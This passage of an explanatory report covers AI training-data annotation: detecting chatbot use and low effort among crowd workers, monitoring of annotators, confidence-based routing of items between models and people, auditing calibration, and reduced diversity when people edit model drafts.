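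The closest evidence concerns human reviewers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a project document under which reviewers must not explain why they suspect an annotator of using AI, because annotators who know the warning signs can conceal them better. Reviewers are also banned from using AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, to review work or write feedback, so automatic review is not universal even among contractors for a leading AI laboratory.

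Rework also gives a bad answer more chances to pass. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of bad answers, and an annotator makes only cosmetic changes after each rejection. If those changes were enough to make each verdict independent, the answer would pass within three attempts 49% of the time:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

In practice, the judge's verdicts on similar answers are probably related, so the true figure should be lower. A company can limit the problem by sending an answer to an auditor after the judge rejects it twice. It should also keep the first version, because the rewrite is an assisted label and may be better only by the judge's criteria.

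### Raters who train their replacements

Meta's judge for written answers relied on prompts, but a company can also train a judge on past human decisions, as Meta did with its AI verifiers for image masks. In that case, the decisions of people who rate or review work become training data for a model that can take over part of their job.

Raters on Google's AI products feared that this was happening to them. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarizes a WIRED report that more than 200 contract workers lost their jobs without warning. Most of them worked through GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns. Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, recruiting writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees.

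The reports don't establish that a model replaced the raters. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* says Google was reportedly developing a model to rate AI responses, but it was unclear whether the model was ready to do the raters' work. Many of the workers believed they were terminated for complaining about pay, and some had tried to unionize earlier in the year.

If a company replaces its raters with a model trained on their decisions, the new ratings are model-generated labels, even though they imitate human ones. The model will also keep applying the standards in its training data when the guidelines or the products change. To notice when those standards are out of date, the company still needs people to rate some new answers without seeing the model's ratings.

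## Detecting low effort and undisclosed chatbot use

A company that asks annotators for their own ratings also has to check whether it is getting them. Some annotators click through items without reading, and others submit a chatbot's answer as their own. Platforms look for both problems using signals such as time per item, repeated answers, pasted text and keystrokes. Some also use software designed to recognize AI-written text.

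### Speed and repeated answers

Time per item is easy to collect, but a sudden increase in speed can be a misleading sign of low effort, as Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches while the software recorded the time of every label.

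The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, with kappa falling from 0.82 to 0.64, but by then their speed had already leveled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on. The early speedup probably came from practice, and a platform that warned people for speeding up would have warned them several batches before agreement fell sharply.

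Agreement was most closely linked to how far apart in time the three students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that end-of-term deadlines led the students to spread out their work in the later batches. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another. The study had no answer key, so it can't show whether accuracy fell along with agreement.

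Runs of identical answers can indicate that someone has stopped reading. In this study, the average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. But careful work produces runs too. If items arrive in random order, the expected average is roughly:

average run length = 1 ÷ (1 − Σ p²)

Here, p is the share of items that get each label. The finished dataset was 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.85 even if the annotator stayed attentive. Runs of five or more are stronger evidence because they increased mainly for two of the students, from the fifth batch onward, when agreement also fell. A platform can make the signal more reliable by checking whether other annotators gave the same items varied labels.

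### Pasted text, keystrokes and screenshots

Chatbot use leaves different traces. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded how 250 people filled in a survey about drones and privacy. They recruited them through Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform for academic research.

Among the 199 participants who were able to paste, 31% copied or pasted something at least once. A single paste is weak evidence of chatbot use, so Xu and Malkin looked for people who copied survey questions out and pasted outside text in, or who pasted repeatedly. Adding those who admitted using AI gave them 46 suspects. They had no independent record of who had used a chatbot, so every comparison below is between suspects and everyone else.

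Frequent switching to other browser tabs sorted people into the two groups with 80% accuracy, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been 77% accurate, because 153 of the 199 people weren't suspects. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same in both groups. Suspects took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Cox reports that reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work treat finishing very quickly as a sign of AI use, but such a rule would probably have missed most of the suspects in this survey.

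Only 67% of suspects correctly answered a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had read a paragraph, compared with 91% of the others. The major chatbots get this question right, so the suspects may have used a chatbot for the written answers and carelessly clicked through the rest themselves.

Keystroke logs can reveal automated typing as well as pasting. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording the intervals between key presses and the use of backspace, because very uniform typing may come from a program. These logs show how text was entered, but not where the ideas came from.

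Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects and sometimes records video, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). A screenshot might show a chatbot open beside the task, but not whether the annotator used it for that task. It can also capture private messages and other people's information.

### How common undisclosed use is

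In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published the first widely cited estimate of undisclosed chatbot use. They paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical papers and received 46 different summaries. To detect chatbot text, they trained a classifier on summaries people had written for an earlier study and summaries ChatGPT had written for the same task.

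The classifier labeled 46% of the new summaries as AI-written at a 50% confidence threshold and 33% at a 98% threshold. Because the sample was small, the margins of error around these estimates run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke data gave the result some support, since at the 98% threshold the classifier labeled as human all five summaries that people had typed without pasting anything. The researchers deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures don't apply to crowd work in general.

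A month later, the same task on Prolific gave a similar result. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 summaries were AI-written.

By mid-2025, the choice of platform seemed to matter more. Using the same survey and entry requirements, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, so some may have been working together.

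The largest study points to a much lower rate. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured chatbot use from chat histories instead of inferring it from writing style or pasting. They recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched their chat histories to their work records by time. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the workers' 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, with no detectable increase over time. While 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, the 5% who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

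In a separate survey, 11% of Prolific workers admitted ever using AI on a study. An indirect method gave an estimate of 14%. Workers reported how many statements in a list were true of them, without saying which, and the estimate came from comparing the counts for lists with and without a statement about AI use.

The 1% figure may miss some chatbot use, because about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high, since regular ChatGPT users probably cheat more than people who rarely use it, and the count includes studies that allowed AI. A language model did the matching, and its verdicts agreed well but not perfectly with people's on a test of 100 submissions (kappa 0.76).

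None of these studies covers a commercial vendor. The tasks that vendors now buy, such as long written answers and rubrics, are more like summarizing an abstract than answering a typical academic survey, so the rate of chatbot use on them could be well above 1%. The evidence from vendors is anecdotal. One contractor told Cox that people on OpenAI projects use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine report on Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to that report, internal documents recorded problems with gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Scale called the report inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers.

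### Asking people not to, and making it harder

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested ways to prevent chatbot use. They divided 720 people into nine groups, with different combinations of requests and technical obstacles. With no restrictions, the share classified as AI-written was 28%. Directly asking people not to use AI lowered it to 24%, as did disabling copy and paste. Doing both lowered it to 16%.

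Self-reports did little to identify the rest. The researchers had strong evidence, such as pasted text containing pieces of the ChatGPT website, that 31 people had used a chatbot, but only 11 of them admitted it.

Trying to prevent chatbot use can make the work worse. In Xu and Malkin's survey on Mechanical Turk, disabling paste reduced suspected chatbot use from 84% to perhaps 28%, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers. One replied "traffic jam" to a question about handling data. Disabling paste also removes one of the platform's best signals of chatbot use.

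The summaries that seemed AI-written kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for those that seemed human. A reviewer or LLM judge who checked only whether a summary covered the main points would therefore have preferred the ones that seemed AI-written. Such a check can't protect a buyer who wants human writing.

### When a detector flags the wrong person

General-purpose detectors of AI text have performed poorly on this kind of material. When Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had ChatGPT write ten summaries, the commercial detector GPTZero caught six. Their own classifier was about 99% accurate in tests, but they had trained it on examples of the same task. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that existing detectors are designed for long texts, while survey answers are often short fragments.

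Companies differ on whether to use detectors. Cox obtained a document that forbids reviewers on an OpenAI project from using GPTZero or any similar tool, on the grounds that they are unreliable. At Scale, supervisors on the Google project were advised to check submissions with the detector ZeroGPT. Researchers also seem wary of detectors. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of people who collect data through crowdsourcing, only five respondents (11%) had used automated detectors.

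Even a good detector can accuse many innocent people when few people cheat. Suppose a chatbot wrote 5% of submissions, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 submissions, 50 are AI-written and the detector catches 45. It also flags 5% of the other 950, which is about 48. Slightly more than half of the flagged submissions are therefore innocent. In general:

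innocent share of flags = f × (1 − p) ÷ [ f × (1 − p) + c × p ]

Here, p is the share of submissions that a chatbot wrote, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest submissions that it wrongly flags. The table keeps the same detector and changes only p:

| AI-written share of submissions | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Innocent share of flags |
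|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 11% |
| 84% | 756 | 8 | 1% |

These rates roughly span the published estimates. The same flag would be strong evidence against a Mechanical Turk worker in 2025 and weak evidence against a typical Prolific worker.

If one flag is enough to lose the job, repeated checks make it more likely that an honest annotator will be dismissed. With a 5% false alarm rate, an honest annotator who submits 20 answers has a 64% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). Requiring five flags in 20 answers would reduce that to about 0.3%, while someone who used a chatbot for half of the answers would almost certainly still reach five. Sehgal and colleagues also recommend combining evidence across a worker's submissions, because a small number of people account for most AI use. These figures hold only if false alarms are independent,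 and a detector may repeatedly flag an honest annotator whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

Text detectors also cannot check labels that contain no text. In the ChatGPT records, 53% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, while Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended questions. Preference data consists mostly of choices, so a detector could check only the written explanation, if there is one. It would also miss the contractor who told Cox about choosing responses at random, or deliberately picking the worst, to sabotage the models.

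Human reviewers make mistakes as well. In Xu and Malkin's survey, two raters judged which responses looked AI-written. They missed 11 of the participants whom the behavioral data implicated and suspected six whom it did not. Reviewers on the OpenAI project have instructions to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue, which should help. But the clues include repetitive wording and heavy use of dashes, and plenty of people write that way.

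### Why vendors supply one model and ban the others

Annotators can find the rules confusing, because a company may expect them to work from the official tool's draft but remove them for opening their own chatbot. HelpSteer3 used model-written drafts and also banned annotators from using outside chatbots.

The rule makes more sense from the buyer's side. When the company supplies the draft, it chooses the model and can store the model's version next to the annotator's, as Meta did. It can then measure how much annotators changed and leave the assisted labels out of a test set. If an annotator uses an outside chatbot, the company doesn't know that a model shaped the answer, or which one. The label goes into the dataset as unassisted, and a buyer could unknowingly train on a competitor's output, which the competitor's terms may forbid. Pasting a task into a public chatbot can also disclose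 a customer's confidential material.

Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects. Dzieza reports that data companies cite the value of human expertise and the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse after training on other models' output. The model collapse argument also applies to the model-written drafts that companies give annotators, so control and record-keeping explain the ban better.

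Enforcement is uneven. On Prolific, researchers paid for 99.6% of the submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues detected ChatGPT use, about the same rate as for other work. Even when a study's instructions clearly prohibited AI, researchers paid for all 60 submissions with a recorded payment decision.

### Monitoring, removal and appeals

Vendors' annotators describe much stricter conditions. Many of Dzieza's interviewees worked for Mercor, which had them install Insightful, a program that tracks computer activity and records working time to the second. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris said the company could deduct time the software classified as unproductive, and that if he didn't type for a few minutes, a message appeared asking whether he had been working. Companies told Dzieza they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

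Nearly every interviewee said that as projects went on, requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank. Chris saw colleagues mention in the group chat that a task had run over its time limit, and the next day they were gone. He began reading instructions off the clock and finishing tasks unpaid to look faster. This also distorts the timing data, because the recorded handling times leave out unpaid work and make the limits look more reasonable than they are.

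Pressure of this kind can encourage the behavior that monitoring is supposed to prevent. A retail expert turned to Copilot and ChatGPT after the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. A contractor dismissed over the "authenticity" of their work told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

Annotators often don't know what the platform is measuring. In an extract published by Longreads, Dzieza writes of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". A contractor working on Google's Bard chatbot had earlier told Fortune (2023) that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said the contracting firm, Appen, was responsible for performance reviews.

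Losing a project doesn't necessarily mean the annotator did anything wrong. In an essay featured by Longreads, a screenwriter, Fowler, describes being hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give "as much notice as possible" when projects change.

On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about Scale's monitoring of workers on Outlier. Noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. Scale rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients'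 confidential information and ensures correct pay. No regulator has found that Scale broke the law.

According to Popular AI, Outlier warns in the notice for its screenshot tool that automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Contributors can refuse the tool, but then they can't work on projects that require it.

To appeal, an annotator needs to know what the evidence is. Reviewers on the OpenAI project are not allowed to explain their suspicions, so an innocent person has nothing specific to answer. Mercor says it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI, but doesn't say what counts as confirmation. Noyb alleges that four Outlier contributors asked for their personal data and received no reply. Records used as evidence against an annotator could also clear them. For example, a keystroke log can show that someone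 typed and revised a text, but this only helps if the annotator or an independent reviewer can see the log.

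## Deciding which items go to a model, an annotator or an expert

People's time is expensive, so companies try to reserve it for items where a person makes a difference. Routing means deciding which items a model, a general annotator or an expert will handle. In principle, each item should go to whoever has the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = price of the label + chance that it is wrong × cost of a wrong label

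Suppose a label costs 1 cent from a model, 40 cents from an annotator and $6 from an expert, and a wrong label costs the company $5 on an ordinary item and $50 on a medical one.

| Question, with the chance that the model, annotator and expert are wrong | Model | Annotator | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this photo show a plant? (1%, 1%, 1%) | $0.06 | $0.45 | $6.05 |
| Is this comment a meaningful question? (30%, 10%, 8%) | $1.51 | $0.90 | $6.40 |
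| Is this advice about a drug dose safe? (20%, 30%, 4%) | $10.01 | $15.40 | $8.00 |

The model is the cheapest choice for the plant, the annotator for the comment and the expert for the drug dose. An item's difficulty alone doesn't justify sending it to a person. If the annotator were wrong about the comment 25% of the time, the model would be cheaper for the comment too, even though the model makes more mistakes.

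Companies know what labels cost, but they have to use indirect signals to estimate how likely a model is to be wrong about a particular item.

### Signals that an item needs a person

The most common signal is the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each label a probability, and a language model can be prompted to estimate its confidence. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer first and then estimate the probability that its answer was correct. They preferred this to using the model's token probabilities, which training on human feedback can make overconfident.

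Beck, Kemeter and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of routing on a land-use task in *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows*. Sending only the low-certainty images to people cut total costs by more than half, with little loss of quality.

Another signal is disagreement between two models, two annotators or repeated answers from one model. It misses errors they share. A company can also train a small model on past items to predict difficulty, or route items by topic, for example by sending every medical question to a doctor. Topic rules catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence within the chosen topic, but the company also pays doctors to answer easy questions.

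### A router for product photographs

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the online retailer Wayfair uses to check whether a photo can serve as a product's main image. The photo must satisfy 11 rules, such as containing no added text and keeping the product as the main focus. Based on predicted difficulty, the router can have Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answer directly, have it reason at length first, or send the photo to a person.

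The researchers trained the router on 6,550 photos that people had already judged. For each new photo, it estimates the chance that each mode is right and the chance that both are wrong. It sends the photo to a person if both modes are likely to fail or if neither is likely enough to be right. Otherwise, it uses reasoning only when the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra computation.

On 1,405 test photos, the results were:

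| Router's choice | Share of photos | Direct answer correct | Reasoned answer correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40.6% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning | 37.7% | 75.1% | 79.6% | 12.5% |
| Person | 21.7% | 39.7% | 33.8% | 50.8% |

The router picked out the harder photos, and on those, longer reasoning did worse than a direct answer. Lyu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 82.8%, but this counts every human decision as correct. With the same assumption, sending an equal share of photos to people at random would have scored about 76%. Only about 78% of the labels were right on the photos that no person saw.

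A simpler router based on the model's stated confidence reached 82.0% while sending 20% of photos to people, so the learned router's main advantage was lower computing costs.

The errors also depended on the rule. The two modes were both wrong about whether the product was the main focus on 17.4% of photos, but they were never both wrong on objective rules, such as whether a person appeared. Lyu and colleagues note that human reviewers sometimes disagree on the subjective rules too. When they do, a clearer rule may help more than another opinion.

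### Confident mistakes

Suppose a model labels 70% of items, and the company believes those labels are 96% accurate. People label the remaining 30% with 92% accuracy, which is lower because they get the harder items. The expected overall accuracy is:

0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 92% = 94.8%

If the model's true accuracy on its share is 88%, overall accuracy falls to 89.2%. The company expects 52 errors per 1,000 labels but gets 108, 84 of them from the model. People never see those 84 because the router accepted the labels based on the model's confidence.

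A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, compared GPT-4o's labels with experts' on three tasks. Their figures imply these error rates among the labels a fixed confidence threshold would accept:

| Task | Accepted above 90% confidence | Wrong among these | Accepted above 95% confidence | Wrong among these |
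|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 17.8% | 16.6% | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 62.5% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| Misinformation | 50.4% | 14.0% | 2.7% | 3.8% |

A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time above the lower confidence threshold and less than 5% of the time above the higher one. GPT-4o did not meet the 10% limit on any of the three tasks. Raising the threshold fixed this for headlines, but for articles it halved the number of accepted labels and barely improved their accuracy. A threshold that works on one project may therefore not work on another.

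A model can look calibrated on average but be overconfident about one group of items and underconfident about another. The router then accepts wrong labels in the first group and sends correct labels in the second to paid reviewers. When Candès and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's confidence separately for groups of news outlets with similar politics, the share of articles the model could label within their error limit rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

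Corrections from the human queue can't reveal this problem because the queue contains only items on which the model had low confidence. Meta's SAM 3 process has the same weakness when an AI verifier wrongly approves a mask.

### Auditing 200 accepted items

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the labels that the router accepted. If the model's true accuracy is 88%, a sample of 200 should contain about 176 correct labels. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary from one sample to another, is:

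√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is about 83.5% to 92.5%, which rules out the 96% the company believed. A sample of 200 is too small to detect subtler problems, such as a true accuracy of 94%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The auditors also have to be more accurate than the model, or the company could mistake their errors for the model's. People probably make fewer mistakes on these items than on the harder ones the router sends them, but using experts or several annotators per item is safer. Auditors should answer before seeing the model's label, because anchoring would hide some of the model's mistakes.

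### Choosing a threshold from checked items

A company can set the threshold using a random sample that experts have labeled. Candès and colleagues propose using the sample to calculate a cautious upper limit on the total error for each possible threshold. Their method then picks the threshold that lets the model label the most items while keeping that limit below the company's target, and experts label the rest.

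With a target of 5%, GPT-4o could label 14% of the articles, 28% of the headlines and 18% of the misinformation items. Training a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to estimate uncertainty itself, raised the share of articles to 42%. Newer models could probably label more.

The 5% error target applies to the whole dataset, and the method counts experts' labels as correct. So if a model labels only 14% of the items, more than a third of its labels could be wrong without exceeding the target.

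*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the error rate among the accepted model labels. The method first identifies the model's mistakes on a set of items with known answers. It then scores each new label by roughly the share of those mistakes about which the model was more confident. A low score means that the model is surer of the new label than it usually is when it's wrong. The method accepts labels with low scores, using a looser cutoff when the model is more accurate overall.

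On a set of difficult math problems with a target error rate of 5%, 4.7% of the labels the method accepted were wrong, compared with 11.3% for the alternative tested. The guarantee holds on average, so a single batch can still exceed the target. This guarantee also requires the checked items to come from the same source as the rest, so a company should check a new sample when its topics change.

### Accurate totals from imperfect labels

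Sometimes a company only needs a total, such as the share of comments that are meaningful questions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many model labels with a few human ones:

estimate = average model label on all items − average of (model label − human label) on the checked items

Suppose a model labels 30% of 100,000 comments "yes". People label a random 500 of those comments and mark 25% "yes", while the model marked 31% of the same 500 "yes". The model overcounts by 6 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the comments is 24%.

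The margin of error depends mainly on how much the model's mistakes vary:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (model − human) ÷ checked items + variance of model labels ÷ all items)

If the model wrongly says "yes" to 8% of the checked comments and wrongly says "no" to 2%, the margin is 2.7 points. With the 500 human labels alone, the margin would be 3.8 points, and reducing it to 2.7 without the model would take about 960 human labels. A poor model widens the margin but doesn't bias the estimate.

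Confidence-driven inference, the method that Gligorić and colleagues propose, chooses more of the human-checked items from those on which the model is likely to be wrong. Unlike a fixed threshold, it gives every item some chance of selection. To keep the estimate unbiased, it divides each correction by that chance, so a mistake on an item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. For an average, the formula is:

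estimate = average over all items of [ λ × model label + checked × (human label − λ × model label) ÷ chance of selection ]

Here, "checked" is 1 if a person labeled the item and 0 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model's labels get. The method reduces λ when those labels are unhelpful.

In five tests, 500 human labels used with GPT-4o gave estimates as precise as about 650 to 2,100 human labels would have given alone. Relying only on GPT-4o's labels was much riskier. One test measured how words such as "expert" and "proven" relate to a headline's stance on global warming. GPT-4o's labels gave a result in the wrong direction, even though the model agreed with people more on this task than on any other.

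Neither method fixes the individual labels. In the example above, the company knows that about 24% of the comments are questions, but 30% are still labeled "yes", and it doesn't know which labels are wrong. A model trained on these labels could predict "yes" too often. These methods are therefore better suited to measuring a dataset or comparing chatbots than to producing training data.

### Calling in experts when annotators disagree

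Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, reduced the work of experts in finance and environmental accounting by sending them only the reports on which non-experts disagreed or had flagged something unclear. GPT-4 extracted greenhouse gas figures from 139 company reports, and two trained non-experts independently checked each one. They agreed completely on 83 reports, and those results became final. The other 56 went to two pairs of experts. The pairs agreed on 28 of these, and all four experts settled the remaining 28 together.

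As a result, 60% of the reports needed no expert review. When experts reviewed a figure, they chose one of the non-experts' answers about 97% of the time.

The 83 other reports may still contain errors, because both non-experts saw the same GPT-4 output and could have accepted the same mistake. In the earlier experiment on emissions data, online annotators mostly missed errors that they needed to apply accounting definitions to spot. The researchers acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee quality and suggest that cautious users use only the expert-reviewed reports. Experts could have measured the risk by checking a random sample of the 83.

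### Dividing preference judgements between people and models

Preference data is harder to route because a close comparison may have no right answer. When people disagree about a pair, a well-calibrated model should have low confidence, but sending the pair to a single annotator adds only one person's preference.

The value of a human judgement also depends on whether it improves the reward model. A company could test this by training reward models on different mixtures of human and model-generated labels, then sending people the kinds of prompts on which their judgements help most. If it routed items by model confidence alone, it could spend most of the budget on pairs that are nearly equal in quality.

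*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference data that combines human and model judgements. The models received almost the same guidelines as the annotators, plus up to eight example pairs with their labels. For more complex tasks, the project added models that could search the web. The examples bring some human judgement into the models' decisions, but preferences that only a model judged are still generated labels.

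### When only the hard items are left

Routing easy items to a model also leaves annotators with slower work, which lowers their hourly pay if the rate per item stays the same. Suppose easy items take 20 seconds, hard ones take 60, and 70% of items are easy. The average item takes 32 seconds, so an annotator paid 16 cents per item earns $18 an hour. If a model takes all the easy items, the annotator earns $9.60 an hour at the same rate. Meta's annotators had a similar change in workload when SAM began to fill in the easier masks.

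Annotators' quality scores also fall when the easy items go to a model. An annotator who is right on 98% of easy items and 92% of hard ones averages 96.2% when 70% of the items are easy, but only 92% after routing, even if they work just as carefully. Beck (2025) warns in *Improving Annotation Quality* that performance-based pay can unfairly penalize people who receive harder items, and argues that pay should reflect effort or difficulty. Companies also need to adjust time limits and accuracy targets when they change the router.

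A steady stream of difficult items is probably more tiring than a mix, though there is little direct evidence on how routing affects fatigue. Beck reports that annotators became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as a task went on, so a person's standards can drift even when the difficulty doesn't change. Mixing in some random easy items would give annotators a break, and the same items could be used to audit the model's accepted labels.

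Routing also makes "30% human-labeled" an ambiguous description of a dataset. If people labeled a random 30%, the company can use their labels to estimate the model's accuracy on the rest. If they labeled the 30% on which the model was least confident, the company can learn almost nothing about the other 70% from those labels, and they would make a misleading test set. Wayfair's direct model, for example, was right on 68% of all test photos but on only 40% of those the router sent to people.

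## Loss of variety when people edit model drafts

When routing sends a writing task to a person, that person may still start from a model's draft. The edited answer may be better than one the annotator would have written alone. But if hundreds of annotators start from similar drafts, their answers tend to resemble one another. An auditor or LLM judge grading one answer at a time can't detect this similarity, because it shows up only when answers are compared.

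### Measuring variety

Variety can mean the range of words and ideas within one text, the differences between texts by different people, or the differences between a trained model's answers to the same question. These don't always change together. A draft can give one annotator's answer a richer vocabulary while making the whole collection more uniform, because the other annotators started from the same draft. Post-edited translations lose some variety of wording, but the source text fixes their content. Edited answers to open questions can lose variety of content too.

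Suppose three annotators answer the question about the houseplant with brown leaves, each working alone:

- *Water it less often.*
- *Check the roots for rot.*
- *Move it away from the window.*

Now suppose they all receive the draft "The plant probably needs less water" and submit these answers:

- *The plant probably needs less water.*
- *The plant probably needs much less water.*
- *Your plant probably needs less water.*

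| Measure | Calculation | Written alone | Edited from one draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | different sequences ÷ all sequences | 12 ÷ 12 = 100% | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% |
| Overlap, averaged over pairs | 2 × words shared in the same order ÷ words in both texts | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Effective number of ideas | e^H, where H is the entropy of the main ideas | 3 | 1 |

Entropy is calculated as for labels, but from the share of answers that have each main idea.

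Researchers also use embeddings to measure variety. An embedding is a list of numbers that software calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction. One minus the average similarity between texts is the variety score.

Counting distinct word sequences can overstate variety. "Water it less", "Give it fewer drinks" and "Cut back on watering" give the same advice but score 100% for variety because they share no two-word sequence. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared measures of variety with the number of groups people made when they sorted answers by idea. Across ten sets of answers, the rank correlation with the number of groups was 0.92 for an embedding measure and 0.39 for distinct two-word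 sequences.

### Essays written with two kinds of model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. With either model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

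Writers used both models about equally. They accepted around 70% of the suggestions, and the models wrote about a third of the text. Only InstructGPT clearly reduced variety across writers:

| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

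The last row depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT scored lowest at every threshold the researchers tried.

The keystroke record showed which words the writers typed and which the model supplied. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied with InstructGPT as without it, so the loss came mainly from the model's text. InstructGPT's five suggestions also resembled one another more than GPT-3's did. This suggests that training on human feedback caused the loss, although the study compared only one pair of models.

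The differences are small, but these writers composed two thirds of each essay themselves. An annotator who edits a complete draft may keep much more of the model's text.

### Better stories that are more alike

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Six hundred other people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

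Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher with access to one idea and 8.1% higher with access to five. Writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test beforehand gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale based on embeddings, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points when writers were offered one GPT-4 idea and by 0.72 points when they were offered up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unassisted stories. Assisted stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on them.

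Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using the model but the writers' work as a whole becomes less varied. Annotators whose pay depends on individual quality scores have the same incentive to use the model's draft.

Nguyen and colleagues had people edit complete drafts, a setup closer to commercial annotation. Participants wrote short stories or proposed explanations for odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one. When everyone edited drafts from the same model, their answers were less varied than unassisted ones but more varied than the model's own.

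In a further test with GPT-5.4, participants could decide whether to accept help. The results below cover everyone who was offered it, with people working alone set at 1:

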